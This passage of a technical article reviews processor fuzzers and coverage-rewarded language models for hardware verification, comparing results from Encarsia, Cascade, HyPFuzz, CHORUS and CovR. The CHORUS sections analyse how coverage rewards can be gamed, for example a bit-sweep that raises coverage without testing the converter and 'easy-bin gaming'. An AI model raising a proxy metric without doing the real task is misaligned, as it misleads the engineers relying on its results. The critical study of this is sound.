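| HyPFuzz | As for TheHuzz, with a formal tool that helps to reach uncovered points |
| Cascade | Nothing, since it uses no coverage feedback |

Nearly all of these are forms of structural coverage. Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues (2026), whose survey is also called *SoK*, examined 52 hardware fuzzers and found that 32 used the design's structure for guidance. Only one used functional coverage from a verification plan. Six reported coverage or reachability but had no pass/fail check of their own, so a run could reach high coverage with no way to recognise a bug.

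The idea is also spreading beyond research fuzzers. Abarajithan and colleagues cite a 2024 Synopsys patent on using coverage history to guide constrained-random generation. They also cite commercial tools from Cadence and Siemens that are meant to speed up closure by learning which stimuli raise coverage.

### A set of bugs whose effects are known

Until recently, researchers compared fuzzers by the coverage they reached or the new bugs they found. Coverage scores can't show whether coverage helps find bugs, and counts of new bugs are hard to compare because teams test different processors or different versions of the same one. Early fuzzers also find the easy bugs, so a better fuzzer built later may find fewer new ones. Bölcskei, Solt and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2025) built *Encarsia* to test fuzzers on the same bugs. It automatically injects faults into a processor's design and checks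 which ones a fuzzer detects.

For realism, the injected bugs are based on a study of 177 bugs in open-source processors that implement RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use. All 177 fit one of two types.

In a signal mix-up, the designer connects the wrong signal or expression. In Ibex, a small RISC-V processor, a designer used a partial result of an access check instead of the final result, which allowed unauthorised access to the debug registers. *Encarsia* imitates such mistakes by picking two assignments at random and swapping their sources. In one example from the *Encarsia* summary, the signal that permits a write to a control register is on after the swap even when the processor has recognised the request as illegal.

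In a broken conditional, a condition gives the wrong outcome for some inputs. The saturating adder that compared its sum with 256 instead of 255 had this type of bug. *Encarsia* rewrites a conditional as a table in which each row pairs a combination of inputs with an outcome, then deletes a row or replaces one of its values with "don't care". For example, if a row allows a write when "request" is 1 and "illegal" is 0, changing that 0 to "don't care" allows illegal writes too.

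The tool produces about a thousand faults of each type per processor, and many of them are useless for testing fuzzers. Some leave the processor unable to run anything, and *Encarsia* can remove these by running a single program and discarding the processors that don't execute it correctly. Others have no effect that software could observe, so a fuzzer shouldn't be penalized for missing them.

Bölcskei and colleagues therefore used a formal tool to prove that each remaining bug can be triggered and that its error can reach a register or signal visible to software. For each bug, the tool has to find an input sequence that does both. The fuzzer still has to find such a sequence itself, and its checker has to detect the error.

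The resulting set, EnCorpus, contains 90 bugs, with 15 of each type for each of three processors: Ibex, Rocket and the more complex BOOM. Each bug comes with evidence that a program can expose it.

### The same bugs with and without feedback

The researchers evaluated DifuzzRTL, ProcessorFuzz and Cascade. Murali and colleagues list RFUZZ as a fourth fuzzer in the study, but the researchers' own summary reports detection rates for only the other three, and their released scripts run only those.

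DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz each detected 41.67% of the injected bugs, and Cascade detected 40%. The comparisons in the released scripts use Rocket and BOOM, which together contain 60 of the bugs, so the percentages correspond to 25 and 24 bugs, a difference too small to rank the fuzzers.

In the more informative comparison, the researchers ran DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz with and without coverage feedback. The two fuzzers use the same infrastructure to generate programs but measure coverage differently. All four set-ups detected the same bugs. If the 60 bugs are treated as a random sample of such faults, the lack of any difference suggests, at 95% confidence, that feedback affects whether a fuzzer detects the bug in less than about 5% of similar cases. Bölcskei and colleagues conclude that these structural measures are "of little help in detecting bugs".

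The two fuzzers also differ in how finely they compare the processor with the reference model, but this did not affect which bugs they detected either. The programs did matter, since different seeds led to different bugs, including some that the feedback had not helped to find.

Solt, Ceesay-Seitz and Razavi (2024) designed Cascade after finding that existing fuzzers generated programs that were too simple or executed only a small fraction of their instructions. They measured a median completion rate of 1.7% for DifuzzRTL's programs, a figure that Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) cite in *HiFuzz*. Cascade builds valid programs from scratch, using an ISA simulator as it generates them. It interleaves calculations with jumps, so where the program goes next can depend on a value it has just computed. An error in that value has a good chance of sending the program down a visibly wrong path. This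 addresses error propagation, which was the weak point of the coverage-directed tests in the avionics study.

Solt and colleagues report that Cascade found 37 new bugs and reached the same coverage as TheHuzz 28.2 times faster, and the same coverage as DifuzzRTL 97 times faster. Unlike those two fuzzers, Cascade is not designed to increase coverage. Its coverage rose as a by-product of running good tests, as it did with the random vectors for the adder.

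On the injected bugs, Cascade was also significantly faster than the two guided fuzzers. Bölcskei and colleagues suggest that collecting feedback slows the search, which is plausible because Murali and colleagues report an overhead of 7% for DifuzzRTL and 71% for TheHuzz. But a 7% overhead can't explain a large difference in speed, and Cascade also generates different programs. Cascade's results show that a fuzzer can do well without coverage feedback. The evidence that feedback added nothing comes from switching it off in the other two fuzzers. Three of the four people who wrote *Encarsia* had also built Cascade, but the comparison with feedback on and off didn't include Cascade.

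Reviewers for the USENIX Security conference reproduced the results, with a small discrepancy. In the software environment that the researchers released, DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz detect three bugs that they had missed in the original runs, one on Rocket and two on BOOM. The researchers suspect that different tool versions caused the change. The fuzzers detect these three bugs with coverage feedback on or off, so feedback still makes no difference to which bugs they detect, although the software environment does.

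### Why new coverage may carry little information

The summary of *Encarsia* offers a hypothesis for this result. A modern processor does many things at once and its parts are closely connected, so nearly any program may produce a new combination of internal values and therefore count as progress.

Feedback can steer a search only if the fuzzer treats some programs differently from others. If 95 of every 100 new programs raise coverage, a fuzzer that keeps those 95 will mutate almost the same pool as one that keeps all 100. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and they say the reasons were outside the scope of their work.

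Wang and colleagues point out that ProcessorFuzz watches registers such as *instret*, which counts completed instructions, and *fflags*, which records floating-point exceptions. These registers change so often that they can dominate the feedback, even though a new instruction count is almost no evidence that a program has reached unfamiliar logic. This can keep the fuzzer within a narrow set of register states.

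*ProcessorFuzz* (2022) reports how many register states each fuzzer had explored when it triggered the hardest bug in the comparison. The count was 303,000 for ProcessorFuzz, 354,000 for DifuzzRTL with its register feedback, and 364,000 for DifuzzRTL without feedback. The paper concludes that higher register coverage doesn't necessarily mean finding a bug faster. Each count stops when the fuzzer triggered the bug, so slower fuzzers had longer to accumulate states. The counts do show that a fuzzer can explore hundreds of thousands of states without being rewarded for finding them.

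A coarse measure has the opposite problem. Abarajithan and colleagues give the example of four multiplexers, each with one select signal. A single short test that switches all four signals from 0 to 1 and back brings toggle coverage to 100%. Yet over ten cycles the signals can follow 2<sup>40</sup> (about a trillion) different sequences. After that test, no other sequence counts as new, so the feedback can no longer guide the fuzzer. A useful measure has to fall between these extremes and respond to differences that matter for bugs. Abarajithan and colleagues add that no search algorithm can recover a distinction that the measure has discarded.

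Bölcskei and colleagues claim only that current structural coverage measures are insufficient, not that coverage can't help fuzzers in general. They are less careful when they write that software research has shown coverage not to correlate with finding bugs, since *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a study that found a strong positive correlation.

*Encarsia* also tested only two coverage measures, the register values of DifuzzRTL and the status-register transitions of ProcessorFuzz. It did not test the line, branch and toggle coverage that chip teams use for closure. The same argument may apply to those measures, but *Encarsia* doesn't establish that.

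### The case for guidance

TheHuzz and HyPFuzz are counterexamples because they use ordinary code coverage. TheHuzz counts activity across the design, whereas DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz track only registers that drive multiplexers. Murali and colleagues say that the narrower fuzzers therefore miss bugs such as illegal debug access, which TheHuzz can expose. HyPFuzz combines mutation with a formal tool that directs tests towards regions the fuzzer hasn't covered.

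Murali and colleagues collected published figures for how many tests these fuzzers needed to find bugs in CVA6, another open-source RISC-V processor. The table shows the four bugs with figures from the original TheHuzz paper. PSOFuzz and MABFuzz are later fuzzers that refine the choice of mutations and seeds. Each fuzzer's developers rebuilt TheHuzz themselves for comparison.

| Bug in CVA6 | TheHuzz, original | TheHuzz, rebuilt for PSOFuzz | TheHuzz, rebuilt for MABFuzz | HyPFuzz |
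|---|---|---|---|---|
| FENCE.I instruction decoded wrongly | 13,600 | 68 | 600 | 10,800 |
| Cache coherency violation not detected | 172,000 | 183 | 1,200 | 215,000 |
| Some illegal instructions can execute | 1,810,000 | 93 | 1,480 | 143,000 |
| Wrong exception type in the instruction queue | 40,200 | 5,550 | 239 | 7,400 |

HyPFuzz needed fewer tests than the original TheHuzz to find three of the four bugs, and about one-thirteenth as many to find the one involving illegal instructions. This is evidence that targeting uncovered points can help find bugs, whereas most claims for these fuzzers are about coverage.

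However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage feedback, because both fuzzers use it and HyPFuzz adds a formal tool. HyPFuzz's advantage could come from the tests the tool helps produce, which may reach states that mutation rarely reaches, whether or not coverage is a good way to choose among those states. Counting tests also leaves out the formal tool's running time. Measuring the value of the feedback would require running each fuzzer with the feedback off but the same seeds and mutations, as Bölcskei and colleagues did for the other two fuzzers.

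The table also gives reason to doubt the baseline. TheHuzz isn't publicly available, so other teams have had to rebuild it from its description, and their results differ widely. For the illegal instructions, the original needed 1.81 million tests, the version rebuilt for PSOFuzz needed 93, and PSOFuzz itself needed 74. The difference between the two versions of TheHuzz is thousands of times larger than PSOFuzz's improvement over its own baseline.

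Other comparisons measure success in coverage alone. Murali and colleagues mention ChatFuzz, which uses a language model to write programs and reportedly reached 97.02% condition coverage in 49 minutes, against 75% in 30 hours for TheHuzz. They say such results are hard to validate without common definitions, and higher coverage doesn't necessarily come with better bug detection. They didn't test this themselves, so ARCUS supports *Encarsia*'s criticism of how researchers evaluate fuzzers more than it supports the finding that feedback is useless.

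There is also some evidence in favour of guidance by functional coverage. Abarajithan and colleagues describe NoCFuzzer, which tests the networks that connect the parts of a chip. Constrained-random testing filled an easy group of functional bins faster, but the guided fuzzer filled harder ones that random testing did not reach within its budget. Unguided testing is the right baseline, although the study again measures success by coverage. The result is useful to a team that needs to fill those bins, but it does not show how many more bugs the team would find.

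HiFuzz, from Wang and colleagues, is a more recent attempt to make coverage guidance work. It replaces mutation with reinforcement learning, which trains a program to choose actions that earn a higher reward. One agent plans the overall structure of a test program, and another decides the mix of instructions in each block. Part of the reward depends on how much coverage increases compared with recent increases. The rest depends on how much blocks of instructions differ from earlier ones, which the system can measure without simulating the processor.

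An agent rewarded for total coverage can keep raising it in the easy parts of a processor while neglecting the hard ones. Wang and colleagues call this a masking effect, and they counter it by measuring coverage separately for each module and adjusting the weights during the run.

HiFuzz was tested on *Encarsia*'s bugs, with 15 of each type per processor and 24 hours for each bug, and reportedly achieved better coverage and bug detection than earlier fuzzers. On Rocket, though, the fuzzers' results were close. HiFuzz also has a new program generator, built on Cascade's, and a separate reward for novelty, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding coverage. It does show that rewarding coverage is compatible with finding more bugs when the generator writes valid, varied programs.

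### Injected bugs and time limits

The injected bugs are the most obvious weakness in *Encarsia*. All 177 surveyed bugs fit its two types, but this is weak evidence that the injected bugs are realistic, because most logic errors involve either the wrong signal or the wrong condition. *Encarsia* also swaps signals at random, whereas real mix-ups often happen between signals with similar names or purposes. How well planted faults represent real ones is a wider problem, but this comparison of the same fuzzer with and without feedback only requires faults that favor neither version.

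These tests may not be entirely fair to coverage feedback. Feedback should help most with bugs that need a long chain of unlikely steps, and those are also the hardest to confirm formally. The open-source version of *Encarsia*'s formal check limits how many cycles it allows for triggering a bug and how many for carrying its effect to a visible point, and it also has a time limit. The original set of bugs relied on a more powerful commercial tool, but every such tool has limits, so selecting bugs that a formal tool can confirm probably leaves out some of the deepest ones. Not all the bugs in the set are shallow, though. Among those the fuzzers missed, *Encarsia* describes corner cases that coverage feedback didn't lead them to, such as a full buffer that causes the processor to discard a value.

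A run longer than 24 hours might also favour feedback, because a guided fuzzer builds on its earlier tests. RTL simulation is about 79 times slower than ISA simulation, by an estimate that Murali and colleagues cite, so a fuzzer runs fewer tests in 24 hours than it would in software. But in the instructions for its public code repository, comsec-group's *Encarsia*, the research group shortens each run from 24 hours to 30 minutes and says that this should be enough to obtain the same results. If so, the other 23 and a half hours added no bugs to the total, even with feedback on, and feedback can't have saved more than half an hour on the bugs it did find.

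This makes lack of time a poor explanation. The fuzzers seem to find a bug either within half an hour, with or without guidance, or not within a day. Feedback could change the outcome only for bugs of intermediate difficulty, and the set may contain few of those for these fuzzers. The result is strong evidence about the 60 bugs but weaker evidence about a campaign of several months on a mature processor, where the remaining bugs are those that half an hour of fuzzing didn't expose.

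The fuzzers missed some bugs for more basic reasons. They didn't test the full instruction set, so they overlooked bugs tied to particular instructions or extensions. Some assumed that a value comes from one place, as the ISA describes, when inside the processor it may come from several. Some also filtered out test programs that resembled known bugs, and the filters were broad enough to hide new ones. Coverage feedback can't fix any of these problems. For example, it only selects among the programs a generator writes, so it can't add an instruction that the generator never uses.

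Bölcskei and colleagues found that the fuzzers left large sections of the designs uncovered. An uncovered section may be a sign that the generator lacks an instruction, which an engineer reading the coverage data can then add. The fuzzer's automatic feedback can't do this, because it only rewards coverage the fuzzer reaches. The researchers say that untested extensions are relatively easy to fix and that fixing them could improve detection significantly.

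## CHORUS, a language model trained with coverage as its reward

Most of the fuzzers used coverage to decide which programs to keep, but the generator that wrote and mutated those programs stayed the same. Reinforcement learning changes the generator. A language model writes stimulus, a simulator measures its coverage, and training adjusts the model to write more of what scored well. Training can therefore reinforce any pattern that raises coverage, whether or not it helps find bugs.

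*CHORUS* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model with coverage as its reward. It started from the model in *LLM4Cov* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by some of the same researchers. The LLM4Cov model was trained to imitate testbenches that had raised coverage, written first by a larger model and later by itself. The CHORUS and LLM4Cov models each have 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. *CovR* (2026) describes another generator trained on coverage rewards.

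### One plus coverage

During training, CHORUS receives a design's RTL and a description of its interface, and writes a testbench. The simulator runs it, and the testbench earns a reward *R*:

- *R* = 1 + *c* if the run produces a valid coverage report, where *c* is the measured coverage, from 0 to 1
- *R* = 0 if the testbench fails to compile, the simulation fails, or the report is missing or invalid

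A testbench that runs but exercises almost nothing earns about 1, and one with full coverage earns the maximum of 2. The formula has no term for checkers or bugs. For the saturating adder, the nine vectors that missed the bug and the random vectors that triggered it hundreds of times would both earn 2. A testbench with a check that stopped the simulation with an error on finding a bug might even earn 0, if the training setup counts this as a failed simulation.

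The training setup follows that of CodeV-R1, a model that writes RTL. CodeV-R1's reward depends on correctness, because the generated code has to behave like a reference design. Stimulus has no such reference. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) notes that coverage and simulator output are enough to judge stimulus, while a full testbench also needs a faithful oracle, a trustworthy source of right answers. Researchers could instead reward the detection of planted faults, but coverage is available from any simulator run. Zhang, Yu and colleagues divide verification into maximizing coverage and detecting bugs, and say they address only the first.

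The model writes four testbenches for each prompt. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each testbench's reward and divides the result by the spread of the four rewards. It then makes the text of the above-average testbenches more likely and the text of the others less likely, without needing to identify which line of a testbench raised the coverage. Because of the division, four testbenches with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% coverage get the same relative scores as four with 90%, 92%, 94% and 96%, so the last few bins of a nearly covered design can influence training as much as the first few hundred.

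### Repairing the weakest draft

Engineers rarely reach their coverage target with a first draft, so CHORUS is also trained to repair drafts. After the simulator scores the four drafts, the training procedure gives the model the lowest-scoring one, along with its error messages or coverage report. The model writes a group of revisions, and the simulator scores them by the same formula. Each update to the model uses both the drafts and the revisions.

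Starting from the weakest draft leaves the model more to repair than starting from one that is nearly complete. A weak draft might have left a port unconnected or never have brought the design into the state it was meant to test. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested this choice by training a second model that always revised its strongest draft. Between updates 400 and 600, the share of trials in which that model reached its coverage target fell from 84.3% to 63.1%. It recovered to 82.7% by the end of training, against 85.5% for the model that revised its weakest draft. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so the temporary drop might not recur.

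### Results on 83 designs

The main test uses 83 hardware designs from a benchmark that Pinckney, Deng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*. About 35 hardware engineers wrote the benchmark's problems. Verification engineers set a coverage threshold for each design, such as 100% for a small cache and 95% for a colour converter. A model gets five trials per design, or 415 in total, and can revise its draft up to three times per trial. A trial passes if the final coverage reaches the threshold.

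The benchmark treats stimulus, checkers and assertions as three separate tasks, and the 83 designs come from the stimulus task. Checkers were the hardest of the three in 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models that Pinckney and colleagues tested, passed 25% of the single-turn stimulus problems, 19% of the assertion problems and 6% of the checker problems. The original stimulus task gave the model only a written specification. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also gave it the RTL, which is closer to how engineers work and makes it easier to target particular lines and signals.

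| Model | First drafts that pass | Trials that pass after revisions | Mean coverage after revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4Cov, before reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 69.2% | 90.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.9% | 85.5% | 95.9% |
| Merged model | 79.5% | 86.7% | 94.9% |
| Distilled model | 78.8% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | 32.5% | 74.5% | 88.5% |

Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate from 69.2% to 85.5%, or 68 more of the 415 trials. The last two CHORUS models in the table combine several trained models. The researchers applied the same training to three checkpoints of LLM4Cov, saved at successive stages, to produce S0, S1 and S2. S2 is the model that reached 85.5%. S0 and S1 scored within about a point of it but did well on different designs. The merged model averages the parameters of all three.

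Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the word-by-word predictions of another, the teacher. Here S2 was the student and S0 and S1 were the teachers. On each training design, the student learned from the better teacher, but only if that teacher's best testbench had earned a higher reward than the student's best. This raised the pass rate to 88.0%, ten more passing trials than S2 alone. Continuing ordinary reinforcement learning instead for the same number of updates gave 85.1%. A gain of ten trials from a single training run is modest evidence for distillation, but the earlier gain of 68 is too large to attribute to chance.

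### Stimulus that reaches deeper into a design

On several designs, the only way to earn more reward was to operate the hardware properly. One is a Sobel filter, which finds edges in an image by comparing brightness across a three-by-three pixel window. To fill the window, it needs nine valid pixels in consecutive clock cycles. S2's testbenches switched the "valid" signal off between pixels, which reset the filter's pixel counter each time, so the window never filled and the filter never computed a gradient. Some of these testbenches still reached 67.4% coverage by exercising the control signals.

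Most of the missing coverage was bits in the gradient and edge outputs that had never toggled. Feeding in nine consecutive pixels is not enough to toggle them. Some of S1's drafts filled the window with identical pixels, which have no edges, so the gradient stayed at zero. The successful testbenches changed the pixel on every cycle. S0, the merged model and the distilled model all reached full coverage in all five trials, while S2 never did, even after 1,000 updates with the coverage reward.

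The cache is a similar case. A cache keeps copies of recently used data, and a line in it is "dirty" if the processor has modified it but hasn't yet written the change back to memory. In this design, turning off the enable signal erases the record of which lines are valid or dirty. To test a read of modified data, a testbench must write a line, modify it and read it back, all with the cache enabled. One of S2's drafts turned the cache off between operations, which erased the state it had just set up. The merged and distilled models kept the cache on and reached full coverage in all five trials, compared with one in five for S2.

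Real bugs often depend on sequences like these, so this is worthwhile progress. But to catch a bug in how the cache handles modified data, the testbench would also have to compare the value it read with the value it wrote, and the reward doesn't depend on whether it does.

These cases also go beyond a limit proposed in Siemens' *Cats != Coverage* (2019), which argued that machine learning could close coverage only where the coverage points correspond directly to input values, and not for the inner workings of a state machine deep in a design. Reading a dirty line depends on stored state, although this cache is far smaller than the designs Siemens had in mind. A language model has an advantage over the methods of 2019 because it can read the RTL that connects the inputs to that state.

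### A mask of ones in the colour converter

The colour converter turns red, green and blue values into hue, saturation and brightness. This involves division, which is slow in hardware, so the design multiplies by a reciprocal from a lookup table. To divide by 5, for example, it looks up the entry for 5, which should contain one fifth. The table has 256 entries of 25 bits, and a testbench can write to it through a data port.

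S2 wrote consecutive numbers to all 256 addresses, starting from 74,565. These numbers fit in 17 bits, so the upper bits of the port stayed at 0. S1 instead wrote a number made of 25 ones, then shifted the ones to the right by one place for each new write:

```systemverilog
wdata = {25{1'b1}} >> i;   // i = 0..99
```

This covers every bit of the port, because each bit is 1 at first and later becomes 0. But each value after the first is about half the one before, and the last 75 of the 100 writes are all zero. Whatever addresses they go to, these values don't make a table of reciprocals.

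Zhang, Lu and colleagues present the sweep as an improvement because it exercises logic that S2 had missed. It can also be interpreted as the causal variant of Goodhart's law, in which someone raises the proxy without advancing the goal. The paper doesn't measure whether the sweep finds more or fewer bugs. With a table like this, the output isn't a correct colour conversion even if the RTL is perfect. A checker that calculated the right hue from the input colour would therefore report false errors, so the sweep is useful only with a checker that computes the expected output from the table's actual values.

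With such a checker, the sweep would be a reasonable test of the wiring, because it could reveal that a designer had swapped two data lines. It does little to test whether the converter gives the right colours when its table is right, which is the converter's purpose. S2's consecutive numbers have the same weakness, so the sweep replaced one artificial test with another that scored better.

The distilled model kept S2's numbers and added random ones. Its code takes a random number modulo 16,777,216, as if to produce 24-bit values. The 25th bit changes only because Verilog's random function also returns negative numbers, which have that bit set. The negative numbers exercised the missing bit in eight of the model's 12 testbenches for the converter, and the reward counts accidental coverage the same as deliberate coverage.

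### Gains near a threshold

The merged model passes 86.7% of trials, compared with 85.8% for the best of S0, S1 and S2, even though its mean coverage is lower, at 94.9% against their 95.8% to 95.9%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues explain that a small gain near a design's threshold can turn a miss into a pass. The colour converter, which has a target of 95%, is a clear example.

| Model | Trials passed, out of 5 | Mean coverage |
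|---|---|---|
| S0 | 5 | 95.6% |
| Merged model | 3 | 95.1% |
| Distilled model | 4 | 94.7% |
| S1 | 4 | 94.4% |
| S2 | 0 | 93.8% |

A model that always passes and one that never does differ by less than two points of coverage. The distilled model passes more often than the merged one even though its average coverage is lower. The merged model's three passing trials each exceeded the target by only 0.6 points.

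Neither number is a reliable guide by itself. Mean coverage counts a failed simulation as zero, so four more failures among the 415 trials would lower it by about a point. The pass rate depends only on which side of the threshold each trial ends on. LLM4Cov had a similar reversal in its last stage of training, when the pass rate for first drafts rose from 48.2% to 50.6% while their mean coverage fell from 77.2% to 76.4%. Its researchers had warned that first drafts might get slightly worse in later stages, because the training aimed to improve results after revision.

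CHORUS's reward contains no threshold, so the model had no incentive to stop just above one. Researchers apply a threshold when they use the pass rate to decide which model is best. DELLA, another way of merging the three models, gave the highest mean coverage, 96.1%, but ranked below simple averaging because it passed only 85.8% of trials. Chip teams use thresholds too, but Arm's sign-off rules required an explanation for every item left uncovered. The benchmark doesn't require one, and a trial at 95.6% counts as a success whatever the remaining 4.4% contains.

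### Easy bins and hard bins

Uncovered bins are rarely a random sample. Suppose a report has 1,000 equally weighted bins, of which 990 are easy to fill and 10 are hard. A testbench that fills only the easy bins scores 99%. One that fills all 10 hard bins and 970 easy ones scores 98%, so CHORUS's reward would rank it lower. Easy-bin gaming means raising coverage through the plentiful easy bins while neglecting the hard ones. A model can drift into it without intending to cheat, because most of the reward comes from easy bins.

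The hard bins are often the ones engineers care about most. *Formal-Verification-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Non-Intrusive Last-Mile Coverage Closure* (Liu, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes the bins left at the end of a project as corner cases, deep interactions between states, and rare sequences of events. In the paper's experiment on OpenTitan's AES block, which encrypts data, a first automated search brought coverage to 241 of 271 bins. A formal tool then proved two of the remaining bins unreachable, and a second search filled 20 more. That left eight bins open at 97.0% coverage, which would have passed a 95% threshold.

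Some hard bins matter much less. One of CHORUS's test designs has a 32-bit packet counter, and its coverage reports list the upper bits as missing. If the counter starts from zero and counts one packet at a time, its top bit changes only after more than two billion packets. No practical simulation would run that long, and the bit probably works if the lower ones do. With equal weights, covering this bit counts as much as covering a dirty read in the cache.

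CHORUS is partly protected against neglecting hard bins because it scores each testbench relative to the others in its group, which magnifies small differences. This works only if one of the four testbenches in the group fills the hard bin. If the model fills it in one attempt out of a thousand, 99.6% of groups contain no example to learn from. The rule of repairing the weakest draft also directs practice towards large coverage gaps and away from the last few bins.

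*LLM4DV* (Zhang, Chadwick and colleagues, 2023) reports results for each design. It repeatedly prompted GPT-3.5 for stimulus, without training it, and each prompt included a sample of the bins the model had missed and some of its most successful earlier answers. One of the designs was a prefetcher, which predicts the next memory address from the pattern of earlier ones. Its coverage model is close to the invented example, with 1,024 bins for patterns of address steps and ten for overflows and transitions. Filling only the 1,024 would give 99.0% coverage.

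The best run filled 1,023 of the 1,034 bins, or 98.9%. The paper doesn't report which eleven it missed. They could be all ten special bins and one pattern, or eleven patterns. The score is therefore compatible with the model gaming coverage by filling the easy bins, but doesn't prove it.

The researchers also made a more informative comparison, between two ways of choosing earlier answers. When they chose by the number of bins filled, coverage of the prefetcher reached at most 987 bins. When they counted each harder bin as 2.5 bins, it reached 1,023. The same change raised average coverage on an instruction decoder from 873 to 1,413 of 2,107 bins. Results varied widely between runs, but coverage rose on both designs. Equal weights had favoured answers that filled easy bins, and this held down even the unweighted total.

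Combining coverage results from several designs can hide a much larger gap. Zhang, Chadwick and colleagues reached 98.9% coverage on the prefetcher and 86.2% on the decoder, but only 5.6% (11 of 196 bins) on a complete Ibex processor. A single report on all three would have shown 85.4% coverage (2,850 of 3,337 bins), even though the processor was almost untested. Covering the processor completely would have added only 5.5 points. A later edition of the paper reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled all 196 bins, so the low processor coverage was due to the model rather than the method.

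Zhang, Yu and colleagues report only averages across designs for LLM4Cov, so readers can't see which designs or bins it neglected, but their rules for selecting training examples would tend to favour easy bins. For the first stage of training, they kept a revision only if it raised coverage by at least 1%, taken here to mean one percentage point. If a design had 1,000 bins, ten of them hard, a revision that filled nine of the hard ones would have raised coverage by only 0.9 points and been rejected. They also required at least 50% coverage to exclude unusual designs, and this probably removed some of the designs that were hardest to exercise.

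The scoring and the selection of examples make it possible for a trained model to learn to avoid hard bins, and an average of 90% or 96% can't rule this out. But none of this shows that a model has learned to do so. Showing that would require results for individual bins before and after training.

### Preference training on the same signal

A model can also learn from coverage without a simulator running during training. In *TB or Not TB*, Nadimi, Filom and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two testbenches for each of many designs. They simulated both and averaged each testbench's code, branch and functional coverage percentages. They labeled the testbench with the higher average "chosen" and the other "rejected", which gave 182,870 pairs. They then trained a model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the model more likely to write the chosen text and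 less likely to write the rejected text.

The researchers also gave more weight to pairs with a larger difference in coverage. If the weight rises in proportion to the difference, then at the start of training a pair 40 points apart has about 40 times the influence of a pair one point apart. This is sensible if small differences are mostly noise. But filling a few more hard bins also raises coverage by a point or less, so this weighting gives little influence to the differences that CHORUS's relative scoring magnifies.

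Functional coverage causes a further problem, because the model writes its own list of bins. Suppose two testbenches both have 80% code coverage and 70% branch coverage. One has a careful list of situations and fills 40% of it, so its three figures average 63%. The other has a single bin that any input fills, so its functional coverage is 100% and its average is 83%. The second testbench becomes the example to imitate. When evaluating their models, Nadimi and colleagues acknowledge that the functional coverage results show only that a model can write valid lists, not that the lists are any good. Yet functional coverage makes up a third of the score that decides which testbench the model should imitate.

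The trained models achieved up to 77% higher code coverage than the models they started from. Their average over 20 attempts per design was still below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the best of their 20 attempts beat Claude's best. Their largest advantage over Claude, 57%, was in functional coverage, for which each model wrote its own bins.

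## CovR, where coverage rose far more than bug detection

Zhang, Lu and colleagues scored CHORUS on coverage alone, so their results can't show whether the extra coverage would have caught more bugs. *CovR*, presented in September 2026, comes closer to an answer. Researchers at Brown University trained a model to write high-coverage stimulus, used that stimulus in two complete verification systems, and measured both coverage and the detection of planted bugs.

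CovR first fine-tuned small open models on 16,514 examples, each pairing a specification and its RTL with a testbench and an explanation of how the testbench reaches its coverage. It then applied reinforcement learning with a reward weighted 0.85 for coverage, 0.13 for successful compilation and simulation, and 0.02 for correct formatting.

### Two systems that write their own reference models

The two systems, CorrectBench and PRO-V-R1, start from a written specification and generate everything else, including the checker. Unlike a processor team with its ISA simulator, they have no independent source of correct answers, so a language model has to write the reference model, in Python.

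In *CorrectBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the language model writes a testbench made up of a driver, which supplies the stimulus, and a Python program, which computes the expected outputs and compares them with the design's. Because that program may be wrong, the model also writes 20 versions of the design from the same specification, and the system runs the testbench on each. If at least 70% of the versions fail the same test scenario, the system treats the testbench as wrong and tries to correct it, unless more than a quarter of the versions pass every scenario. This judgement was right for 88.85% of the testbenches evaluated. The method relies on the 20 versions containing different mistakes. If a specification is easy to misread in one particular way, the versions and the Python program may all contain the same mistake, and the system will then accept a wrong testbench.

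*PRO-V-R1* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also uses voting. It generates five reference models, keeps the most consistent one, and lets another agent correct individual expected values. An 8-billion-parameter model was trained to write both the test inputs and the reference models. During reinforcement learning, a reference model earned its main reward only if it matched the correct RTL on every test. The test inputs earned theirs if they ran successfully with the reference model, but got no reward for being demanding, so a faulty reference model could earn the full reward on tests that never reached its fault. CHORUS has the opposite gap, since its reward doesn't depend on the checker.

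CovR replaced only the stimulus in both systems. In CorrectBench, CovR's testbench replaced the driver. PRO-V-R1 reads its inputs from a file that lists their values at each clock cycle, so CovR simulated its own testbench, recorded the inputs, and converted the recording into that format.

### The four comparisons

The researchers tested each system on two sets of designs: 203 mostly small ones from the benchmarks VerilogEval and RTLLM, and the 83 harder ones from CVDP (the *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* benchmark) on which CHORUS was tested. They reported four measures for each complete environment, meaning the stimulus and checker together:

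- **Runs:** the share of environments that execute successfully.
- **Passes the bug-free design:** the share that report no error when the design is correct.
- **Detects all ten:** the share that detect every one of ten mutants of the design.
- **Coverage:** the average of line, branch, condition, toggle and state-machine coverage, counted as zero if the simulation fails. For the CVDP designs, this is relative to the benchmark's own target.

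Each cell gives the percentage with the system's own stimulus, then with CovR's.

| System and designs | Runs | Passes the bug-free design | Detects all ten | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectBench, 203 designs | 43.4 → 64.5 | 36.0 → 22.2 | 6.9 → 9.4 | 20.8 → 43.1 |
| CorrectBench, 83 CVDP designs | 9.6 → 48.2 | 8.4 → 14.5 | 1.2 → 0.0 | 1.4 → 25.6 |
| PRO-V-R1, 203 designs | 93.6 → 94.1 | 52.2 → 48.3 | 28.6 → 32.0 | 67.2 → 79.3 |
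| PRO-V-R1, 83 CVDP designs | 89.5 → 92.8 | 42.2 → 36.1 | 1.2 → 1.2 | 38.2 → 55.4 |

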